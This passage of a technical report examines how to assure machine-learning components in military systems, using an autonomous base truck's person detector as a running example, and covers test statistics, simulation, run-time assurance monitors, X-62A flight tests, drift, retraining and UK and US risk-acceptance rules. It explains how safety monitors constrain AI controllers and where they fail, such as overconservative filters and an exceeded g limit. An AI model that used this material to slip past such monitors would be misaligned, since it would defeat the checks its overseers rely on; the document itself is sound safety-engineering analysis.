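*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also weights results by use. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test in that paper and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix of tasks. Zhao proposes combining this weighting with models of dependence and judging errors, but nobody has yet validated the combination.

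### When simulated tests count

A computer can run a million simulated approaches in far less time than soldiers can walk 30,000 real ones. If the detector misses nobody, the formula supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 330,000, but only for simulated people. Littlewood and Strigini noted that as simulation makes large numbers of tests practical, the main doubts shift to the test equipment and the method of judging the results.

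Dong and colleagues set three conditions for relying on simulation. The team must be able to justify the simulation's realism, the scenarios must cover enough of the conditions of use, and the team must check the simulator with some real testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also calls for a firmer statistical basis for claims about realism and for deciding when to stop testing.

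The most useful check for the truck would be to stage the same approaches in both settings and compare the results case by case. Easy approaches would reveal little, because the detector would succeed in both. The team should include approaches in deep shadow and by partly hidden people, where it expects some misses, and see whether the detector misses the same ones in each setting. Even then, 1,000 matching results could not rule out a difference that appears once in 10,000 approaches.

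The value of simulation also depends on the part under test. If the team has measured how the real brakes behave, a simulator can give strong evidence about the brake controller, which receives only scores and positions. Evidence about the detector is weaker because any detail of a rendered image might affect its output. A miss in simulation is still worth investigating, since the team can stage the same scene with a real person.

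### Whether process evidence can fill the gap

When testing cannot show that software is reliable enough, standards usually rely on how its developers worked, as the US standard does with its level of rigour. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

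The evidence that good practice leads to a particular failure rate is weak even for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much recommended practices help. In 2011, users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability they could claim from following it.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest a more defensible inference. Code review and mathematical proof are meant to remove every fault, so they are evidence that a program might be free of faults, rather than that it fails at some low rate. The truck's brake controller is short enough that it could plausibly have no faults, in which case it would not fail however long the truck runs.

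This reasoning does not extend to the detector. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six data sets, which found persistent errors. A team can follow its training procedure perfectly and still produce a network that misses people. Process evidence for a learned component therefore has to support a claim about how often the component fails, and that requires a record of how earlier products of the same process performed.

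To claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the detectors a process produces meet their targets, a company would need a record of 29 earlier detectors from that process, all of which met their targets. Each detector would need its own test or service record, and the detectors would have to be reasonably independent of one another. Detectors that began from the same weights and learned from many of the same images might fail in the same situations. No such record seems to exist for military person detectors, so the 90% prior confidence in the earlier calculation would be hard to defend.

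Doubt about a safety claim can affect the overall risk more than the failure rate claimed. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives the example of new airliners, 90% of which meet a target of one accident in ten million flights and 10% of which have one in 100. A passenger who does not know which kind they are on faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Similarly, if an assessor is 90% sure that the truck's detector misses one person in a million, but thinks it might otherwise miss one in 100, the overall chance of a miss is about one in 1,000. If testing could show that the worse rate was at most one in 1,000, the overall chance would fall to about one in 10,000.

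Process evidence is more useful for checking the conditions that a test result depends on. Records can show that developers never saw the test images, that the team chose the network before the final test, and that the version on the truck is the one the verifiers tested. Without such records, 29,956 approaches without a miss may show very little.

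## Limiting what a learned component can do and controlling its changes

If the team cannot show from testing and process records that the truck's detector is reliable enough, it can redesign the truck to rely on the detector less. In run-time assurance, engineers leave the network unproved and surround it with conventional software that checks for approaching danger while the system is running and takes control when necessary. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes run-time assurance as a filter between the main controller and the machine. One team can then design the controller for performance while another designs the filter for safety.

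Fighter aircraft already carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers built it for human pilots, who can lose consciousness in hard turns. The US Air Force Research Laboratory treats it as the leading example of an approach that could also limit what AI controllers do.

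### Monitor, switching rule and fallback

On the truck, the monitor is a short program that reads a laser scanner ten times a second to find the distance to the nearest solid object ahead. It does not need to recognise people. The fallback is to brake fully to a standstill. The switching rule sets the distance at which the monitor overrides everything else and brakes.

That distance depends on how far the truck travels before it stops. If v is its speed in metres per second, t the delay before the brakes grip and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is:

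d = vt + v²/(2a)

With the same half-second delay and deceleration of 5 metres per second every second as before, the truck needs 5.86 metres to stop from 20 km/h. The rule must also allow for the 0.56 metres the truck covers between scanner readings and a possible scanner error of 0.3 metres. If the team wants the truck to stop a metre short of the object, the monitor has to brake when the object is 7.7 metres away. On a wet road, where the deceleration might be only 3, it has to brake earlier.

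| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road | Monitor brakes at, dry road | Monitor brakes at, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.2 m | 3.7 m | 4.3 m |
| 20 km/h | 5.9 m | 7.7 m | 9.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 17.9 m | 20.3 m | 28.5 m |

A monitor that used the dry-road figure on a wet road could let the truck hit someone at about 9 km/h, even if the monitor's code had no faults.

The team also has to decide when the monitor hands control back. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes designs that return control as soon as the danger has passed from "latched" designs, which keep control until a further condition is met. A latched monitor on the truck might keep control until a supervisor has checked the road. Another option is a filter, which adjusts commands slightly instead of replacing them. A filter could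 cap the truck's speed at about 13 km/h when an object is 5 metres ahead, and at about 7 km/h when it is 3 metres ahead.

Every version reduces performance somewhat. The scanner cannot tell a person from an empty cardboard box, so the truck will stop for both. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that fallbacks are usually safe but disruptive, so designers must balance safety against the mission. Designers could reduce needless stops by having the monitor recognise people too, but it would then need its own neural network, and safety would again depend on a learned component.

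### What the team has to prove instead

Run-time assurance moves most of the burden of proof to parts that engineers know how to check. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out what this would mean under the airworthiness handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. Without a monitor, engineers use verified properties of the controller and the vehicle to argue that the whole system is safe. Adding a monitor reduces the number of these properties they need to verify, but they must also verify a set of properties for the monitor.

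Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. The first requires a plan for verifying every function of the control system, and they concluded that an argument about the monitor could satisfy it. The second requires engineers to evaluate how the software could contribute to hazards. The argument only partly meets this criterion, because it covers only the hazards that the monitor's limits prevent.

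The evidence they call for is mostly conventional. It includes limits that an authority has approved, models of the vehicle and of outside disturbances, known delays, and simulations of extreme cases. For the truck, this would mean measuring how it brakes when fully loaded and going downhill on a wet road.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims more broadly that a network "may still contain surprises" without affecting the system's safety. That is true only of surprises that lead to a danger the monitor can detect. The European space industry has been more cautious. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends running learned models inside a "safety cage", but excludes software in the highest criticality category from its guidance.

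### Four conditions for the argument

The argument from a monitor needs four things to be true:

1. The danger is observable without the network.
2. A safe fallback exists.
3. There is time to reach it.
4. The monitor is sound, meaning that it steps in every time it needs to.

The Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 already requires contractors to look for observable attributes of a system that could trigger a safety measure. Whether they find any depends heavily on what the network does.

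| Condition | Truck's person detector | Aircraft flown by a network | Target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger observable | Mostly, with a scanner | Yes for height and boundaries, harder for other aircraft | No |
| Safe fallback | Stop | Turn away and keep flying | Hold fire, which may not be safe |
| Time to reach it | Yes, unless someone steps out close to the truck | Only if the monitor acts early | Often seconds, and none after launch |
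| Sound monitor | Engineers can check it against measured braking | Depends on a model of the aircraft | Nobody can write the rule it would apply |

The truck comes closest to meeting all four, but it does not meet them in every case. The scanner may miss someone lying below its beam. If a soldier steps out from behind a parked lorry 3 metres ahead, the monitor will react correctly, but the truck will still hit the soldier at about 19 km/h. A speed limit of 12 km/h beside parked vehicles would let the truck stop in time. The monitor is therefore not enough without an operating rule, and the safety case has to include both.

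An aircraft's height and position are easy to measure without the network, but the aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre that stays safe throughout. The monitor must therefore predict several seconds of flight and act well before the aircraft reaches the limit. In combat, a predictable turn may also expose the aircraft to an enemy.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included Air Force researchers, states that existing runtime assurance designs are known to be overly conservative and can in principle still lead to safety violations. Correcting one of these faults can make the other worse. If a designer makes the monitor wait longer to avoid needless interventions, its predictions have less room for error.

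The argument mostly fails for a classifier that labels vehicles as military targets. The classifier could label a civilian lorry a missile launcher, and engineers gave a network the task of telling the two apart because they could not write rules for it. A conventional monitor can still restrict the area and hours in which a weapon may fire. These limits reduce how many people an error could harm, but they do not reveal whether a particular label is wrong. A second network might catch some errors, though it could make the same mistakes as the first. Holding fire is a safe fallback when the target is a parked lorry, but it could let an approaching missile hit a ship.

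### What the UK aviation regulator recommends

British military aviation adopted this approach in guidance on 10 October 2025. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025, MAA/RN/2025/04) covers AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It is informative guidance, so most of it is recommendations.

The authority's starting principle is that AI is conceptually like any other way of developing a system and needs enough evidence of the right type. It accepts that low-level requirements and their verification are significantly different for AI, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. It could not prescribe a way to resolve these problems "without architectural mitigation". Safety cases should include all the risks associated with AI and the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them.

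For early uses of machine learning in aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority recommends:

- suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets;
- models that stay fixed once engineers begin integrating them into the aircraft;
- use only within a defined operational design domain.

It adds that designers can use the system's architecture to make an AI component less critical, for example by including safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques to bound the overall system behaviour". Systems that adjust their own behaviour in service would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

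The route to approval depends on the equipment. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a formal review item and agree the assurance approach with the authority. Air traffic equipment has a similar procedure, which would apply to a virtual "co-controller" that helps detect conflicts between flights. For uncrewed aircraft outside the certified category, the level of scrutiny depends on the risk to other people. If such an aircraft contains an adaptive safety function, the authority expects a shortfall in assurance, which may call for a "safety net" architecture, a manual override, a kill switch or restrictions on use.

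If an applicant cannot show compliance because standards are lacking or the AI is too unpredictable, the authority says the applicant should still gather evidence from trials, testing and analysis, and keep monitoring performance for counter-evidence. Testing cannot cover every foreseeable condition or replace sound development, so designers should assume that the AI may behave anomalously and mitigate the effects. They should also make the AI component less critical as far as practicable.

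An earlier notice, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), was much shorter.

| Subject | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of AI | "Inherently non-deterministic" | Conceptually like any other development approach |
| Protection | Fail-safe modes | Monitors built by traditional means, safety nets, overrides and kill switches |
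| Fixed models and a defined domain | Not mentioned | Recommended for early uses |
| Adaptive systems | Not mentioned | "Significant certification challenges" |
| Role of testing | Rigorous trials where standards are lacking | Trials, analysis and continued monitoring, with a warning that testing cannot cover everything |
| Standards | Promised a suite of them for military aviation | Lists outside guidance, including AMLAS and EASA's |

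The later notice is more useful to a designer because it describes a kind of system the authority might approve. It also drops the phrase "inherently non-deterministic", which was an error because a fixed network is not random. But the authority does not specify how good a monitor must be or which of the four conditions it must meet. A team with a target classifier could follow every recommendation and still have no monitor that detects a wrong label.

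### The X-62A flight tests

The US Air Force has put AI in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at its Test Pilot School in California. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's main protection is a system of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The limits allow only part of what an F-16 can do. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this leaves the pilot room to recover.

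In December 2022, AI agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, the Air Force Research Laboratory reported. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency and one of the organisers, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is based, reported that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air.

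DARPA said the AI broke none of the training rules that protect pilots, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported the programme manager's statement that safety pilots never had to take control from the AI in 21 missions before the dogfights. He would not disclose who won the dogfights because the results are classified.

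These flights are weak evidence that the AI itself is safe. Even if all 21 had tested the same software, they would support only the claim that a safety pilot would have to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights. But Edwards counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights, and engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

The safety argument did not depend on the agents. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called them "completely unproven robots", yet classed every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The school's commandant similarly told Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, that the X-62A could test very immature software without putting the crew or aircraft at real risk. This argument is sound for flight tests, but a combat aircraft without a safety pilot, near an enemy and using more of its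 performance, would need a different one.

The safety trips end the experiment whenever they act. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler filter on the same aircraft. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current position and finds h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback command:

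command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the filter shifts control to the fallback as the margin h shrinks. The fallback has a 5% share of the command when βh is 3, a 37% share when βh is 1, and full control when h reaches zero.

In September 2024 the team completed 14 tests over five flights, with pilots trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above a floor of 18,700 feet, below a ceiling of 22,700 feet and inside its boundary, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. To enforce that limit, the software only capped the command and relied on a simple model of how the aircraft would respond. The real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues describe their safety guarantees as formal, but the guarantees apply to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point flying in still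 air.

The tests also exposed problems that no limit covered. The aircraft bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing towards the floor, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter began to act relatively far from the floor, which is the overcaution that Miller and colleagues describe. A tighter filter could reduce the bobbing but would leave the pilot with less control.

A human flew the aircraft in all 14 tests. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a related filter to supervise a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The flight evidence for AI control and for the filter therefore comes from separate tests. A filter should work regardless of who or what produces the commands, but a network might push against the limits in ways that a test pilot would not.

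### When the world or the network changes

The simplest way to meet the Def Stan 00-055 objective on adaptive behaviour is to fix the network's weights before delivery. A fixed network can still become less reliable when conditions change, for example if the base issues new winter uniforms or mechanics fit a different camera. Engineers call this decline "drift". In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor both the AI's performance and whether it is still within its operational design domain.

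The truck's scanner can help with this. Whenever the monitor stops the truck for something the detector did not report, the truck can save the images for someone to check. Most will show boxes and branches, but some may show people. This method is slow, however, because misses are rare. Suppose 20 trucks each drive 10,000 km a year and meet one person every 100 km. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 will miss one person every five years. If drift makes it ten times worse, it will still miss only two people a year. The team should therefore also track conditions such as light levels, clothing and camera settings, and treat a change in them as a warning.

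Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a different component. Under Def Stan 00-056, contractors must keep a "build state definition" for each item they deliver, recording exactly what it consists of. The truck's definition would have to cover the weights, the braking threshold, the monitor's code and the camera. JSP 936 extends similar control to all data that influence the AI's output, including labels and other descriptive information. Without a record of which images and labels produced which weights, the team could not tell whether a new fault came from new images, corrected labels or a changed training setting.

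After retraining, the team must repeat old tests (regression testing) as well as run new ones. For the truck, they could replay recorded approaches and investigate every case where the new network misses a person the old one detected. These recordings help find lost abilities, but repeated use makes them a less reliable measure of the miss rate. Demonstrating a miss rate of one in 10,000 afresh takes about 125 days of staged approaches. A team that retrained every month could stage only about 7,200 approaches between versions, enough to support a claim of about one in 2,400.

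Software companies often release updates continuously, with programmers writing the next version while the last is still in testing. The Ministry of Defence warns that this can cause problems in dependable systems, because hurried choices accumulate and become harder to repair. A safety case describes a specific build, so when the build changes, the contractor is supposed to amend the case, its report and the command summary immediately. The ministry concedes that "in practice a judgement needs to be made", because updating the documents costs money and leaving them alone makes the argument less accurate. It offers no test for when a change is small enough to ignore. Counting the changed lines or weights does not provide one for a retrained network, because a small adjustment can alter how the network handles a rare case.

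Run-time assurance can limit how much of the safety case must be reopened when a learned component changes. If the claim that the truck will not hit a solid object depends only on the scanner, the monitor and the brakes, retraining the detector does not affect that part of the case. The X-62A team could change agents within hours for the same reason. Retraining does reopen any claim that relies on the detector itself, such as the claim that the truck will slow down for someone beside the road who may step out. The safety case should separate these two kinds of claim so that everyone can see which ones a new network reopens.

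Contractors must also plan, as far as is reasonably practicable, for restoring the previous version if an update goes wrong. Restoring it is safe only if the old network still suits current conditions. If the team retrained the network because of new uniforms, the truck may have to stop work until a better version is ready.

### Models that a supplier controls

The Ministry of Defence expects the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI developed for it. It tells its teams to consider access to and ownership of data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. Teams must also check whether foreign export controls could prevent Britain from maintaining or modifying the AI.

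These terms are harder to obtain for a commercial general-purpose model. Suppose the army uses a language model to turn written orders into delivery routes for the truck. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier could change it without changing its name. The truck's build state would then change without the contractor's knowledge, and the safety case would no longer describe the system in use. A contract can require notice of changes and continued access to a named version. Conventional software on the truck can also reject any route that leaves the approved roads, whichever model produced it.

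A dispute that went to court in 2026 raised, among other questions, whether a supplier's ability to alter its model is itself a security risk. The Pentagon had designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

A ministry can avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. It then has to find faults and install corrections itself, and it may still lack the training data needed to repeat the supplier's work. JSP 936 requires the person who owns the risk to understand a model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses before reusing it. If the supplier will not provide that information, it is safer to give the model a task in which conventional software can check every output that matters.

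## Who accepts the remaining risk, and by what test

Monitors, operating rules and version control can reduce the risk from the truck's detector, but some will remain, and somebody has to decide whether the army may run the truck anyway. That decision involves four roles, and the safety case is easier to trust when different people fill them.

| Role | Who fills it for the truck in Britain | What they do |
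|---|---|---|
| Argue | The contractor | Produce the evidence and usually write the safety case |
| Check | Safety auditors and the Defence Safety Authority | Look for errors and breaches of the rules |
| Accept | The accountable person | Judge whether the risk is ALARP and tolerable |
| Bear | Soldiers, civilian staff and visitors on the base's roads | Live with the result |

AI companies often combine two of these roles, because a company that releases its own model both argues that the model is safe and accepts the risk.

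### Accountable persons and duty holders

The accountable person's title depends on the regulations that apply. DE&S's *SEP Leaflet 17 2023* (2025) defines this person as the individual accountable for operating safely, and lists as possible titles the senior responsible officer, the lead user and three kinds of duty holder. According to an earlier edition, DE&S's *S&EP Leaflet 17 2023* (2024), the senior responsible owner, who leads the acquisition programme, is accountable for risk to life until equipment enters service and has a duty holder. Different officials are therefore accountable for the truck's trials and its daily use.

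Duty holders were introduced after the Nimrod inquiry, at first only in military aviation. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026) now applies the duty holder system in all domains to activities with a credible and foreseeable risk to life, if ordinary safety arrangements are inadequate or regulations require it. The four levels are executive, senior, operating and delivery. Executive duty holders appoint senior ones, who appoint those below them. Each appointment is made by a letter that the appointee must formally accept. The senior duty holder sets how much risk the two lower levels may hold.

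The authority to accept a risk depends on a person's appointment, not their rank. Duty holders should control the money needed to reduce a risk, or have enough influence to get it, because otherwise they would have little choice but to accept the risk. They also need direct access to their superior and, in most circumstances, the authority to stop the activity.

Two details fit learned components badly. First, a Ministry of Defence footnote defines a risk to life as an outcome with "a high probability of resulting in a fatality". Read literally, that would exclude a truck that kills one person every 10 million km, although the main text asks only for a credible and foreseeable risk. Second, duty holders should take an approved course within three months of appointment, but when the Ministry published JSP 936 in November 2024, it had not set competency profiles for AI roles. An official could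 therefore be fully qualified to hold the truck's risk without knowing why 30,000 test approaches by the same 100 soldiers are weak evidence.

The Ministry of Defence rewrote these rules in September 2026 to match its reorganisation into four "Defence Areas". According to its *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), the Areas' leaders are the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Permanent Secretary, the National Armaments Director and the Chief of Defence Nuclear. They serve as executive duty holders only for specific activities. The reorganisation changed who holds the top posts, but a named person still answers for the risk.

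### Who checks the argument

Under Def Stan 00-056, contractors audit their own safety work, and the Ministry of Defence can also appoint an independent safety auditor. The ministry tells contractors to assume that this auditor will need the data behind the safety case, which for the truck includes the images, labels and test logs. The standard refers to an auditor "if appointed", so a project may not have one, but the ministry's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) calls for independent assurance of every equipment safety case.

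An auditor can recommend changes but cannot accept the risk. Similarly, within DE&S, the safety manager is responsible for the rigour of the process and someone else makes the safety decision, so the safety manager does not have to defend a decision while checking the work behind it. The Nimrod auditors showed that independence is not enough without competence and persistence.

The Defence Safety Authority writes defence safety regulations, checks compliance and investigates accidents. It is independent of the people who run military activities but is part of the ministry. Its director general acts for the Secretary of State through the Permanent Secretary, who also leads one of the four Areas, owns the department's main safety risk and chairs the Defence Safety Committee. The committee can challenge senior leaders, but the Ministry of Defence does not let it decide how to reduce a particular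 activity's risk or who pays. A duty holder who briefs the committee about the truck and hears no objection still has to make the decision.

### Signatures in the American system

In the US, the grade of a risk determines who can accept it. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official must accept each risk before the programme exposes anyone to it, and a user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. Under the acquisition policy that applied before late 2025, the programme manager accepted Low and Medium risks, the program executive officer accepted Serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepted High ones. If the truck's team could not finish its software tasks, the risk would be graded High by default, and that top official would have to decide whether to accept it.

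In November 2025 the Pentagon announced that portfolio acquisition executives, with authority over wider groups of programmes, would replace program executive officers. The authority to accept serious risks would probably pass to them, but a programme should check its service's current delegations before anyone signs a risk acceptance.

Fixing who must sign for each grade of risk makes it harder to keep an awkward risk at a junior level. However, the signatories also answer for cost and schedule, and the users' representative may want the equipment as much as they do. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, point out that the people a defence system puts at risk may not be the ones who decide about it. The users' representative speaks for the unit that will run the truck, but not for a cook who crosses its route every morning.

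British rules give the cook slightly more say. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) requires each Area to tell the people concerned about risks and controls, and these people should include trade union safety representatives where applicable. They can object but have no veto.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence added a separate chain of approval for the ethical risks of AI. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Project owners must tell this officer about any medium- or high-risk use of AI. Large or ethically significant projects should also have an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance. Each organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance.

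The level of approval depends on the project's ethical risk:

- Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation.
- Major risks go to a body that covers the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee.
- Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, or exceptionally to ministers.

For risks rated major or above, JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that the project record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level.

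The rating assumes that the planned controls are in place and "working as intended", which is generous for a learned component. If the truck's team assumed that the laser scanner always worked, it could rate the risk as minor and keep the decision within the organisation. A fairer rating would use the scanner's measured performance.

It is also unclear how this officer's job fits with the duty holder's. When AI moves from development into use, the new organisation's officer must "understand and accept the risk" of using it. Under Def Stan 00-056, however, only an accountable person may judge a risk ALARP and tolerable. There is no conflict if one person holds both posts, which JSP 936 seems to allow. Otherwise the two should record what each has accepted, or each may assume the other has examined the test results. The reorganisation adds to the confusion, because the ministry wrote JSP 936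 for its earlier structure.

### When assurance risk is too great

JSP 936 rules out adopting AI when assurance risk is too high. This risk depends on whether the AI's performance can be demonstrated, not on how often it fails, so an excellent detector might still fail the test if nobody can show that it is excellent. Assurance risk can come from imprecise requirements, lost traceability, excessive complexity, unpredictable outputs or adaptive behaviour.

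The Ministry of Defence says that confidence in a system must match the reliance people place on it, which suggests a practical way to apply the rule. Suppose the team has stopped after 1,000 approaches without a miss, so the upper limit it can claim for the miss rate is still 30 times the permitted rate. That evidence falls far short if the detector alone decides when to brake, but it may be enough if a remote driver controls the truck and does not need the detector. The team can meet the rule by gathering more evidence or by relying less on the detector. There are fewer options for a target classifier, because no conventional monitor can detect a wrong label.

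Without this rule, a badly understood system might satisfy ALARP. But two things weaken the rule. Risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate, so an official who wants the capability may also decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. The ministry also tells projects that cannot yet comply with JSP 936 to understand the risk and plan how to comply. That advice is sensible when a project lacks templates, but it should not excuse a lack of evidence about whether the truck will hit people.

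### ALARP when good practice is unsettled

An argument that the detector's risk is ALARP has three premises: that the team has followed good practice, that it knows roughly what further measures would achieve, and that the cost of each measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Good practice is hard to identify while standards are in draft. For new technologies, the Ministry of Defence accepts that contractors may have to borrow emerging standards from other fields, such as the car industry, and expects them to keep up with changes in the rules. A reviewer could reasonably ask why a team had not used separate test data, fixed weights or a conventional monitor, because published guidance recommends all three. There is no record of how many accidents any of these measures prevents, so using them shows that a team has been careful but not that the risk is low.

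A judgement that a risk is ALARP can also go out of date. The Ministry of Defence wants users to review equipment safety cases at least every two years. In that time, a cheap new sensor could make a previously impracticable measure practicable, so the truck's accountable person may need to review the case more often.

The second premise depends on a failure rate that the team may not know. Suppose 20 trucks drive 1 million km in their lifetimes and meet 10,000 people, and one in ten of the people the detector misses dies. Fitting all the trucks with laser scanners would cost £600,000 and catch nine in ten of the people the detector misses. For the calculation, the ministry values preventing a death at £2 million.

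| What the team believes about the detector | Expected deaths without the scanner | Value of the deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| It misses one person in 10,000 | 0.1 | £180,000 |
| It probably misses one in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that it misses one in 100 | 1.09 | £1.96 million |

The scanner costs about three times its benefit in the top row, but in the bottom row it is worth buying even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The team's best guess about the detector is the same in both rows, so the doubt alone justifies the scanner. A team that used only its best guess in the calculation would leave the scanner out.

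Even in the top row, someone has to decide whether three times is "grossly" more. In its diagram of tolerable risks, the Ministry of Defence lets a project reject a safety measure near the top of the band only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but near the bottom the cost need only exceed the benefit. The scanner could therefore be optional for a low risk and compulsory for a high one at the same price.

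ALARP can be too strict for a new technology. A team can always collect more images or run more tests, and if nobody knows how much this would help, nobody can show that it isn't worth the cost. While the new system waits for approval, soldiers keep driving the old trucks, which may be more dangerous. ALARP can also be too lax, because a dangerous system passes if nobody has yet invented a practicable way to improve it.

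Excessive strictness is easier to manage, because an official can weigh the harm caused by delay against the benefit of reducing the risk further. Laxness is more serious, and the protection against it is a separate judgement of whether the risk is tolerable. The Ministry of Defence blurs this judgement with the ALARP test. It says that a risk is tolerable "under most circumstances" when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, which is the definition of ALARP, so an accountable person who followed that sentence would apply the same test twice.

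Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest treating safety as a set of constraints, of which sufficient risk reduction is only one. They describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging them underneath. The army could require its truck to stay still after any contact until someone has checked around it. This rule would add little burden and does not depend on an estimate of how often the situation will arise.

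### At least as safe as what it replaces

The army could instead compare the truck with the soldiers who now drive supplies around the base. Under this test, called "globally at least equivalent", the new system must be no less safe overall than the one it replaces. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence says the test may be appropriate where existing performance targets are acceptable. One of its examples is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned the route.

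The comparison needs a measured baseline, and the army may not have one. Suppose soldiers have driven 2 million km on the base without killing anyone. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates above 1.5 deaths per million km. The truck's target allows 0.1, so the soldiers could still be 15 times as dangerous as a truck that just meets its target, or considerably safer than it.

The conditions also have to match. Soldiers may drive at night, in snow and on public roads, while the truck works only in daylight on the base. A fair comparison would use only the soldiers' daytime driving on the same roads, which leaves even less data. Koopman and Widen consider the lack of a comparable baseline a serious problem for claims that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers.

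Even a perfect measurement of total risk would leave open the question of who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people used to die each year, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would now die, including 40 pedestrians. The technology would pass a test based on total deaths, but pedestrians would have good reason to object. The truck has a milder form of the same problem. Removing the driver removes the risk to the driver, so the total risk can fall even if people on foot are in more danger than before.

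Real incidents can be concentrated too. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district also has an unusually high number of emergency calls, so this does not prove that robotaxis perform worse there. Even so, the cluster is a reason for an official to ask where failures happen as well as how many there are.

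The army could make the test fairer by requiring that no identifiable group be worse off. For the truck, the groups might be pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. But each group would need its own baseline, and data are already scarce for the base as a whole.

Equivalence also cannot replace the ALARP duty on British employers. If a cheap scanner would make the truck much safer, the army cannot leave it out just because human drivers are no better. The comparison is more useful for judging whether a risk is tolerable, because it shows the risk people on the base already face.

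### Who sets a numerical target

A fixed target, such as one missed person per million km, avoids the need for a baseline. It also lets the contractor work out how much testing to plan, and makes it harder for anyone to relax the standard after a disappointing result. However, someone has to derive the target and defend it. AMLAS leaves that to the wider safety process, and the contractor has an interest in a lenient target. The Defence Board sets the ministry's general appetite for safety risk, and the senior duty holder limits what junior duty holders may accept, but neither step produces a miss rate for a person detector.

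Braun and colleagues describe a common way to set a risk target. Engineers choose a measure of risk, take a reference value from similar systems, then divide the permitted risk among the parts of the new system and its operating conditions. Braun and colleagues warn that society's expectations are often inconsistent, and that the public may still reject a system that meets its target. Engineers define risk by probability and severity, whereas the public also cares about how harm happens and who caused it.

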